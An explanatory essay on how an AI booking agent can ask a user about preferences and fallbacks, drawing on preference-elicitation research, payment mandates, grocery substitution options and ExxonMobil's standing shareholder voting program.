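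For that purpose, each kind of question has a different weakness. An answer about attributes applies to hotels Ana has never seen, but the agent can't tell from "a short walk matters most" how much she would pay for one. An item question can supply the price, even if the item is imaginary. Her ranking put no upper limit on the value of a minute, so the agent could ask whether she would pay $210 to sleep in the same building as the meeting. That is $30 more than A and saves five minutes, so she would be paying $6 a minute. If she says no, the agent knows that F is better for her than D, because D is worth its price only if she values a minute at more than about $7.78. If she says yes, the choice between D and F stays open, and she may have said yes only to avoid walking in the rain.

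### Questions that pay off later

A question that isn't worth asking for one trip may be worth asking if the answer will help on several. If answering bothers Ana as much as losing $5, the $3.17 she would gain in the choice between D and F doesn't justify the question, but the $6.34 she would gain over two such trips does.

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of question. In its example, asking about a user's preferred seat carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer adds 0.05 to the value of each flight booking. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, however many flights the user takes. But over four bookings the answer adds 0.20, which is more than the penalty for asking once.

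One program estimates how often each kind of task will come up, tests how much knowing each missing preference would improve the result, and subtracts the burden of asking, including the user's loss of privacy. In tests on simulated users with up to 20 tasks each, about a third of the preferences worth learning were worth it only because the agent could reuse them. An agent that valued each question by the current task alone learned 5.1% of these, while the program learned 80.3%.

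Asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking nothing. The method depends on guessing what the user will do next. It also depends on her answers staying true, so a seat preference is better to ask about than her view of one particular hotel.

### Keeping track of a fallback

Once Ana has given a fallback, the agent has to remember it and notice when it applies. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (Tao, Tao and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a written record alongside the conversation. One part lists facts from the shop's systems, such as what is in stock. The other lists the user's goals, the conditions each one depends on, and whether it is active, pending, completed or blocked. When a new fact shows that a condition no longer holds, the agent marks the goal as blocked and turns to the fallback.

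In their example, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a full-size one with clicky switches and coloured backlighting. If the shop has none, he would take one with no backlight. He also wants to exchange a thermostat. The agent finds that the only clicky keyboard with coloured lights is too small and out of stock. The agent marks that goal as blocked, activates the fallback and finds a full-size clicky keyboard with no backlight for $269.16. It then tells the customer what happened and asks him to confirm both exchanges.

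The shop also has a full-size clicky keyboard with a white backlight for $244.91. An agent looking for the closest match might well choose it because it is cheaper and has a backlight. According to Tao and colleagues, an ordinary agent that relies on the conversation alone may make that choice, or forget the thermostat. Only the customer's stated fallback shows that he would rather have no light than a white one. The agent in the published conversation acts on this fallback, although the conversation never shows him telling the agent about it.

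With GPT-5.5, the record raised the average score on simulated shop tasks from 77.5% to 80.5%. The share of tasks the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 46% to 51%. Much of the benefit seems to come from remembering facts. In a test with GPT-4.1, the whole system raised the score by 3.1 points, and removing the part that tracked conditions reduced that gain by only one point.

Writing a condition down doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In another of the paper's examples, a user has to take a later train to an activity that starts at 14:00. The agent calculates that she will arrive at about 15:45, then offers to move the activity to 15:30. Ana's agent should check both its first plan and the final booking against her conditions.

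### Groceries and payments

Grocery delivery services such as Instacart already ask about fallbacks. For each item, a customer can usually accept the best match, name a replacement or ask for a refund. Asking for a refund means that only the first choice is acceptable. Naming a replacement gives the shopper a second choice, and accepting the best match lets the shopper decide.

Choosing "best match" for a grocery substitution is quick, and a poor guess about pasta does little harm. But the closest match to a carton of oat milk might be the same brand's almond milk, which someone with a nut allergy can't drink. Customers can save effort by choosing "best match" for most items and naming a replacement, or requesting a refund, where a wrong guess would matter.

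When an agent pays on someone's behalf, the seller also has to trust the instructions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, included an "intent mandate", which a shopper signs in advance if she won't be present for the purchase. In the first version, the mandate contained a plain-language description of what she wanted and an expiry time. It could also restrict the agent to certain sellers or products and require purchases to be returnable.

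The mandate's list of permitted products gives the agent substitutes, but it doesn't show which one the shopper prefers. She would have to put "A if possible, otherwise B" in the written description, which a seller's software may be less able to check. Ana's agent would therefore still need her ranking to choose well among the rooms it is allowed to buy.

### Standing votes at ExxonMobil

Some instructions last for years. In September 2025, ExxonMobil began letting small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends. *New ExxonMobil program for retail shareholders aims to promote greater participation* (2025), by Davis Polk, the law firm that helped design the program, reports that individual investors held nearly 40% of the company's shares but voted only a quarter of them.

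Proxy authority normally lasts for one annual meeting, but the SEC's staff said it would not object to the programme. Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* explains that shareholders can apply the instruction to everything, or to everything except contested board elections and major transactions such as mergers. The second version is a good model for Ana because shareholders who choose it delegate routine matters but keep the decisions most likely to need fresh thought.

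The instruction has no expiry date. ExxonMobil sends a reminder each year, and a shareholder who does nothing stays enrolled. Anyone can cancel at no cost, but McGuireWoods (2025) points out that cancelling affects only meetings for which the company hasn't yet filed its final proxy statement. After that filing, the shareholder has to override the instruction by casting her own vote. An agent with standing orders from Ana needs a similar rule for bookings it has already started.

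When people enrol, they can't know what they will be voting on. At the May 2026 meeting, ExxonMobil asked shareholders to approve moving its legal home to Texas, and 71.3% of votes were in favour. Some shareholders who had enrolled the previous autumn may never have considered the move.

The choice of default also favours whoever wrote it. Exxon Mobil's automatic voting program votes enrolled shares as the board recommends. By March 1, more than 100,000 shareholders with over 3% of the company's shares had enrolled, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). Their holdings equal about a tenth of the shares that small investors had been leaving unvoted. A New York City police pension fund proposed adding other standing options, such as independent policies, customized ones or a general vote against management (PRI, *Board-Aligned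 Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*). The proposal failed with 23.5% support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Shareholders Strike Down Changes to Retail Voting Program* (2026). Enrolled shares followed the board's recommendation on this proposal too, unless their owners overrode it.

The programme continues, though a police pension fund has sued over it. Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas* reports that a federal judge has moved the case from New Jersey to Texas.

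Votes from people who would otherwise stay silent can change how a result looks. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) describes a 2025 vote at Goldman Sachs on bonuses for two executives. About a third of the votes cast opposed the bonuses, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. If those holders had all voted with the board, opposition would have been about 25%.

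The SEC's proposed *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would give companies more freedom to vote people's shares on proposals missing from the company's own materials, but would let each shareholder refuse in advance. An agent could similarly ask Ana at the start whether it may choose for her if a hotel she hasn't seen turns up.

### Can people say in advance what they would want?

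All these questions assume that Ana can predict her own wishes, and there is good reason to doubt that she can. In the experiments on lost first choices, shoppers often rejected the second choice they had named. People also form preferences only when they see the options.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that asks Kate which drink she likes. She says Coke. The next day she is sleepy and wants tea. By the third day she prefers coffee when she is sleepy. Her first answer was true, but it didn't cover the later cases, and the robot had no reason to ask again because it already had an answer. Liang and colleagues prove that an agent that only asks beforehand can repeat the same mistake indefinitely after a preference changes. If the user corrects its first mistake each time, it makes about one error per change.

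Corrections work better for drinks than for hotels, because Kate can send back a Coke, while Ana has already spent the night. The agent can still ask Ana afterwards whether F was a good choice and update her instructions for her next trip.

The doubt also applies to some questions more than others. When Ana names a fourth-choice hotel, she is predicting how she will feel about something she has barely considered, and she could be wrong. Setting a limit of $190 or saying whom to call if she is in the air is a decision, so it can't turn out to be false in the same way. Even if she regrets the limit, the agent was right to keep to it.

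Her forecasts are useful when nobody can reach her, because the agent would otherwise have to rely on its own, which are usually based on less information. If she can answer within minutes, the agent can ask for her limits and reasons now and wait until a hotel fills up to ask about most of the specific hotels. By then she will know which hotels are free and how tired she is.
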